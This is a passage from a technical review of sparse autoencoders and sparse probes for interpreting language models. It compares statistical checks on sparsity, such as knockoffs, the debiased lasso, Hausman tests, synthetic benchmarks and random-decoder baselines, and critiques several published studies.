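Bypass also did not solve the wider disagreement between seeds. With or without it, only 44–68% of latents across whole dictionaries had a match. It made little difference to sparse probes either. On four text-classification tasks, it changed the average accuracy of probes on 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model.

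The clearest practical benefit was in choosing which latents to change. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by altering five of its top 50 latents, without affecting sentences where only a noun other than the subject had changed. On Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 0% with the standard SAE and 37.5% with bypass. Excluding from the ranking any latents that overlapped with PC1 raised the standard SAE's rate to 31.9%, so some of the benefit is available without retraining. The gains on GPT-2 and Qwen were below ten percentage points.

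A dense component is easiest to remove when it is a single direction. The dense latents that Sun and Stolfo studied may span dozens of directions, and 200 ordinary features spread over the whole space share no single direction to subtract.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues propose a correction for features that are not sparse enough for an SAE to recover. Their *weighted SAE* multiplies the error in each coordinate of the activation by a weight γᵢ before squaring it. The goal is to bring the training loss closer to the error that matters, which is the difference h between the true code and the SAE's code. When the SAE has the true directions, they show that the two differ by

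hᵀ(DᵀΓ²D − I)h

where Γ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Ideally, the weights would make DᵀΓ²D equal to the identity matrix.

Under superposition, no choice of weights can make DᵀΓ²D equal the identity, because DᵀΓ²D has rank at most d and the identity has rank m. No M could perfect the debiased code for the same reason. Bringing DᵀΓ²D closer to the identity does not necessarily help either. If the directions are spread evenly, giving every coordinate a squared weight of d/m brings DᵀΓ²D as close to the identity as its rank allows, but this only multiplies the loss by a constant, so the same SAE still minimises it. The formula is therefore a weak argument for reweighting, and the case for reweighting rests on experiments.

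On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, weighted SAEs estimated the true feature strengths better than standard SAEs when many features were active, and reconstructed the activations about as well. Cui and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They scored each latent by how well a language model could predict its activity from a short description. Weighted SAEs scored higher on every layer, by 3.8 percentage points on average.

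This shows that the latents became easier to describe, but not that they moved closer to the network's features. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs with random decoder directions scored almost as well as trained ones on similar tests.

Cui and colleagues want larger weights on coordinates that mix fewer features, and they treat high variance as a sign of such coordinates. In the synthetic experiments, each coordinate's weight was its variance. In a layer with massive activations, that rule would give the largest weights to the few coordinates that already dominate the error. Delisle and Tan tested roughly the opposite on Qwen, rescaling activations so that their principal components had more equal variance. Error outside PC1 fell by 39.4%, slightly more than with bypass under the same budget, but total error rose to 2.4 times its original level.

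### Confidence intervals for sparse probes

The debiased lasso suits probes much better than codes. A probe is an ordinary regression of a label on latents or neurons, each labelled text can supply one independent row, and collecting more texts raises n. The method would estimate each latent's coefficient in the best linear predictor of the label, holding the other latents fixed, and give a confidence interval for it. As *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* notes, the lasso's own coefficients don't indicate statistical significance. Even wide intervals would be useful. Two latents with a correlation of 0.95 have standard errors about three times as large as uncorrelated ones, which would give a researcher reason not to name one of them as the latent for a concept.

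However, nobody seems to have applied the debiased lasso to activation probes. A brief search of preprints found only statistics papers, none of which used neural activations.

The main obstacle is probably the number of relevant latents. With 4,000 labelled examples and 16,384 latents, √n / log p is about 6.5, so the standard theory covers only a handful of nonzero coefficients. In the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, accuracy usually kept rising up to hundreds of latents. A researcher could avoid this limit by estimating the latents' covariance matrix from unlabelled text, since the tests for dense coefficients work when that matrix is known. But the text would have to resemble the labelled examples. Rare latents would also remain a problem, because a latent that fires on one text in 10,000 will probably not fire in any of the 4,000 examples, and then the labels contain no information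 about it.

Even with valid confidence intervals, we would detect little of a weak dense signal. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated latents contribute equally to a label with a variance of 1 and together determine it completely. Each true standardised coefficient is then 0.032. If the other latents are treated as noise, the standard error with 4,000 examples is 0.016, so each true coefficient is two standard errors from zero. After a standard correction for testing 16,384 latents, an estimated coefficient has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero to be significant, so only about four of the 1,000 would pass.

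Most probing labels are also yes-or-no, but the formulas above are for numerical labels. Probes would therefore need a version of the formulas for logistic regression, or one that allows the noise to vary between inputs.

### Controlling false discoveries

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies another statistical method, *knockoffs*, to SAE latents. For each latent, the analyst creates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide. An L1-penalised classifier is then trained on the originals and copies together. Each latent's score W is the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its copy's coefficient.

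An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so large negative scores show how many large positive ones to expect by chance. For a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method finds the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and selects the latents with scores of at least t.

Enkhbayar tested latents from one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative sentiment. The test included only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of the SAE's 32,768. The method selected 129 of these at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 had scores of −0.158 or below.

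The guarantee requires the copies to have the same joint distribution as the latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances. But real latents aren't normally distributed, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of inputs. The 10% rate is therefore approximate, and nobody has checked how accurate it is. Even with perfect copies, it would be an average over repeated experiments, so the error rate among these 129 could be higher.

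Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents tested carry no information about sentiment. The method does not support this, because it controls false discoveries but not missed ones. The test also measures only whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so a selected latent might only be a proxy for one of the 32,256 left out. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% does not settle this either, since Enkhbayar measured it on the training data.

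Knockoffs do not require a sparse coefficient vector, unlike the usual debiased lasso, but they are less informative when the vector is dense. If all 512 latents affected the label slightly, any selection of latents would have a false discovery rate of zero, even a random one.

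## How can one tell that the sparsity assumption has failed?

With real data, nobody knows the true coefficients or features, so researchers need checks that work without them. Economists have found two such checks for regression. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2026) studies regressions that estimate the effect of one variable, the treatment, and include many other variables, called controls, to remove confounding. Sparse methods assume that only a few controls matter and select those.

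### Recoding the predictors

Suppose an outcome changes at age 50. One indicator for "over 50" captures this with a single coefficient, but if each year of age has its own indicator, dozens of them need the same nonzero coefficient. Least squares estimates the same treatment effect with a full set of either kind of indicator, because the two sets can represent the same functions of age, but a sparse method may give different estimates.

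Kolesár and colleagues repeated three published analyses with different but equivalent codings, such as using a different reference category or subtracting a different value from a variable before squaring it. These changes don't affect least squares. The table gives one outcome from each analysis, with standard errors in brackets.

| Effect studied | Samples, controls | Published sparse method | Range after recoding | Least squares |
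|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion rates on violent crime | 576, 294 | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.239 to 0.107 | 0.006 (0.755) |
| White war deaths on Black workers' share of semi-skilled jobs | 4,903, 2,252 | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.685 | 0.118 (0.126) |
| Moral values on voting for Trump in the primaries | 1,544, 824 | −7.78 (1.54) | −9.27 to −7.08 | −5.32 (2.66) |

In the first analysis, recoding changed the sign of the effect. Kolesár and colleagues also prove that sparse codings are extremely rare. If a signal depends on one of p predictors and we rotate the predictors at random, the signal stays approximately sparse with probability roughly p^(−p/4), which is less than 10⁻²¹ for 50 predictors. Few researchers would choose a coding at random, but many use whichever coding their software applies. Kolesár and colleagues could not determine the coding in 76% of 47 highly cited papers that used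 sparse methods.

If the results change with the coding, a researcher needs a reason to expect sparsity in the coding they chose. The original coding may still be right, since one coding may be sparse and the others not.

### Comparing sparse estimates with least squares

The second check tests sparsity in a given coding, and requires more samples than predictors. One version applies an idea from the economist Jerry Hausman. If the sparsity assumption is true, the sparse and least-squares results are estimates of the same number, and the sparse one is more precise. The sparse estimate's error must be uncorrelated with the difference between the two estimates, because otherwise some weighted average of them would be more precise than the sparse estimate. The variance of the difference is therefore the least-squares variance minus the sparse variance.

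With constant noise variance, p controls and n samples, assuming sparsity can typically reduce the variance of an estimate to no less than 1 − p/n times that of least squares. If there are a fifth as many controls as samples, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of at most half the sparse estimate's standard error, so a gap of more than about one standard error is evidence against sparsity. Some researchers report a sparse estimate alongside least squares to show that their result is robust, but Kolesár and colleagues point out that a disagreement discredits the sparse estimate, not the least-squares one.

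The other version compares the residuals of the lasso and least squares. Take 10,000 samples, 1,000 uncorrelated predictors and a noise variance of 1. If only a few predictors matter and the lasso finds them, its squared residuals add up to about 10,000. Least squares also fits some of the noise, which lowers its total to about 9,000. The gap should then be 1,000, give or take about 42.

Now suppose that all 1,000 coefficients are 0.01. Each is about one standard error from zero, so the lasso drops nearly all of them, and their signal adds about 1,000 to its squared residuals. The gap grows to 2,000, far above the test's cutoff of about 1,180. The test can therefore detect a dense signal made of coefficients too small to detect individually.

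Kolesár and colleagues applied the Hausman test and two residual tests to seven outcomes from the three analyses. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the outcomes, and for five of those six, at least one did so in every coding they tried. All the rejections in the original codings had p-values below 0.5%, too low to be explained by running three tests.

But most of the rejections concerned how the controls predict the treatment. That test rejected sparsity for five outcomes, while the test of how the controls predict the outcome rejected it for two and the Hausman test for one. The evidence that the outcomes themselves depend on many controls is therefore weaker than the overall count suggests.

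Failing to reject sparsity is weak evidence for it. Kolesár and colleagues have no general result on how often the tests detect a dense signal, and for violent crime the least-squares estimate is so imprecise that the Hausman test had little chance of rejecting sparsity. They recommend least squares unless p is close to n or larger, because assuming sparsity can improve precision only a little when p is much smaller than n.

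### Applying these checks to probes

Rotation is easy to try on a probe. It changes the lasso's predictions but not those of least squares or ridge. It can also distinguish two cases from an earlier section, in which a concept was present either in ten neurons or in all 10,000. Ordinary probing could not tell them apart, because a probe on ten neurons had an R² of 0.91 in both.

In the first case, the best ten coordinates after a random rotation give an R² of only about 0.11, because the rotation spreads the concept over 10,000 coordinates. In the second case, R² rises to about 0.99, because the rotation makes the concept's weights unequal, so the best ten coordinates carry more of it than any ten neurons did. A large drop in accuracy after rotation is therefore evidence that a concept is sparse in the original neurons. These figures assume independent noise of equal size on every neuron,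 so the contrast would be less clear in a real network.

The least-squares comparisons need more labelled examples than predictors, so 10,000 examples would be enough for 2,304 activation coordinates but not for 16,384 latents. A researcher could instead test a smaller set of latents chosen without using the labels. In the Hausman test, the treatment would be a single latent whose coefficient the researcher wants to estimate.

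A rejection would mean that the label depends on many of the neurons or latents in the regression. The network might still represent the concept sparsely, since the same label might depend on few latents in a better SAE. If the probe is only for prediction, the coding matters less. As Kolesár and colleagues note, a test set measures predictive accuracy directly but cannot check a single causal effect.

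### Recovery on realistic synthetic data

For SAEs, researchers can generate data in which sparsity holds by design. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with a synthetic model much larger than the 50-feature one described earlier. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one sibling can be active at a time. Other correlations link features across the model. The average feature has an overlap of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B would have a similar overlap.

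They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples and measured recovery in two ways. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs latents one to one with features and averages the absolute cosine similarity of their directions. The *F1 score* measures how well each latent detects the feature it matches best, combining precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

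SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not necessarily recover features better. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first few latents to reconstruct activations without the rest, had the best MCC and F1 but explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. Stronger correlations between features raised the variance that most SAEs explained and slightly lowered F1, as we would expect if latents mix correlated features.

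No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations, trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.97. The SAEs therefore failed to extract information that was linearly recoverable from the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their data only partly support this. They show that SAEs can fail when features are sparse and linear, so a poor SAE is not evidence that a language model's features are dense, but they cannot show that a language model's features are sparse. The SAEs also had only one latent for every four features, so feature hedging probably accounts for some of the failure.

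### How much can unrelated directions explain?

A matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time. It picks the direction with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which increases the overlap between features. Most SAEs explained less variance as the overlap grew, but matching pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit was fitting the overlaps instead of learning the features.

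A simple calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose an SAE has m random directions and activates the K that have the largest inner products with an activation x. Each of these directions contains a little of x plus an unrelated remainder. When the SAE adds them up, the parts along x accumulate and the remainders mostly cancel. With the best scaling, the sum explains about

S/(S + 1)

of the squared length of x, where S is the sum of the squared cosines between x and the K directions. For K = 25 and m = 4,096, this is about 12% in 1,536 dimensions and 45% in 256. It is true of any x, whether or not x has a sparse code. Matching pursuit can exploit these chance overlaps especially well because it picks each latent to fit whatever the previous ones left over.

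More elaborate inference does not always cause this problem. Choi and colleagues also used an iterative method and recovered nearly all the features in their synthetic data, although those features were independent of one another.

### Is the test in *Sanity Checks* fair?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active. They counted a feature as recovered if any latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Three of four kinds of SAE found almost no features when all were equally common. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, the same three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

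These SAEs explained 71% of the variance, only slightly more than random directions could. The formula above gives about 63% for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with 20 active, and the SAEs that failed in the simpler test explained about 67%.

The setting is also unusually hard. Under the earlier rule of thumb, k log(m/k), sparse recovery needs 102 dimensions, but only 100 are available. The same rule gives 210 for the model in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 768 dimensions, and 1,020 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions and an estimated 200 active features. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has an overlap of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour.

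However, the task was possible, since the TopK SAE recovered nearly all of the equally common features. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can miss a recoverable dictionary even with the right size and L0, but the 7–9% figure is not a reasonable estimate of what SAEs recover from language models.

To address the concern about realism, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on data from *SynthSAEBench*. TopK again recovered features best. Matryoshka SAEs did worst, although they had done best in the original benchmark, which did not include TopK. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and the reversal suggests that rankings of SAE designs depend heavily on such choices.

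Choi and colleagues suggest that some synthetic studies may report success and others failure because they differ in the number of features and in how unequal the features' frequencies are. They note that nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model.

### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models with some parts fixed at random values. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions and another fixes the encoder's. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, can learn but must keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

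| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. On tests where a language model predicts a latent's activity from a short description, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

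Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. But the single-latent probing score they quote comes from the frozen decoder, while the scores for variance explained and editing come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. Across three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

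The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can move until its cosine similarity is 0.6 with the feature and 0.8 with its starting point. A typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.02 with the feature. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn much about the network's features, so its good editing score is weak evidence against the test. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it did much worse at editing in this layer.

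Probing and description scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for both. It still scored 0.64 on single-latent probing, where guessing gives 0.50, but only about 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7.

With the decoder's directions drawn uniformly at random, SAEs explained 43% and 40% of the variance in two Gemma layers and 27% in a Llama layer. These figures are close to those from the earlier formula, which gives 41% for the Gemma layers and 30% for the Llama layer without assuming anything about the activations. The trained SAE explained much more, 85%, so it learned real structure in the activations, though not necessarily the right features.

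Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen TopK SAEs also scored almost as well as trained ones on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on synthetic data does not carry over to language models. This doesn't follow from their results, because if these scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the right features, they aren't evidence that TopK missed them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They found latents about as interpretable as those in trained models, possibly because a random model still receives real text. Each token in that text is one of many thousands, so the model's activations may get sparse structure from the input. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

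None of these baselines removes sparsity from the activations. A researcher could do so by training an SAE on normally distributed random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These vectors have no preferred set of feature directions, because many dictionaries generate them equally well. If an SAE trained on real activations reconstructed them no better than this SAE reconstructed the random vectors, at the same L0, its reconstruction quality would provide no evidence of a sparse code.

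### Which scores track true recovery

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations. One part of the study used 35 SAEs trained on data from *SynthSAEBench*, where recovery can be measured. Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well. When the label depended at least partly on features the SAE had room to learn, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and MCC was 0.48 to 0.87. But the score stops being informative for good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

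Two other scores did badly. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* measures whether deleting the latents for one concept damages that concept's probe more than the probes for related concepts. At its standard setting, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. *Spurious Correlation Removal* measures how much deleting latents reduces a probe's reliance on a misleading cue. At its standard setting, it ranked an SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, its correlation with MCC was −0.64. At that setting, both scores also fell as SAEs on Gemma-2-2B trained for longer.

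The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin estimates that, with one evaluation per SAE, this version can distinguish two SAEs whose single-latent accuracy differs by 0.004, while the older version, which uses five datasets, needs a difference of 0.035. A single run of the older version would therefore not be enough to detect the gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in *Sanity Checks*. SAEs with similar designs were hard to distinguish even with the newer version.

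Chanin could not test description scores or fact editing in this way, because both need real text or a real language model. All 35 SAEs were also trained on data with sparse codes. We therefore cannot infer from the correlations whether a score would fall if the features were dense, or whether an SAE could score well on features that do not exist.

The table lists the main checks, including three from earlier sections.

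| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recode or rotate the predictors | A sparse estimate that depends on the coding | Whether any coding is sparse | The regression data |
| Hausman test | Omitted predictors that bias one coefficient | Dense effects that leave that coefficient unchanged | More samples than predictors |
| Residual test | Many small effects that add up | Which predictors matter | More samples than predictors |
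| Synthetic data | A method that fails even when features are sparse | Whether real features are sparse | Assumptions about the features |
| Random baselines | Scores that an SAE can earn without learning features | Whether a better score means correct features | Extra training runs |
| Decoder similarity | An L0 that is clearly too low | Features without fixed directions | SAEs at several L0s |
| Agreement between seeds | Unstable latents | Errors that every run shares | Several training runs |
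| Refitting | Latents with the wrong strengths | Latents with the wrong directions | One trained SAE |
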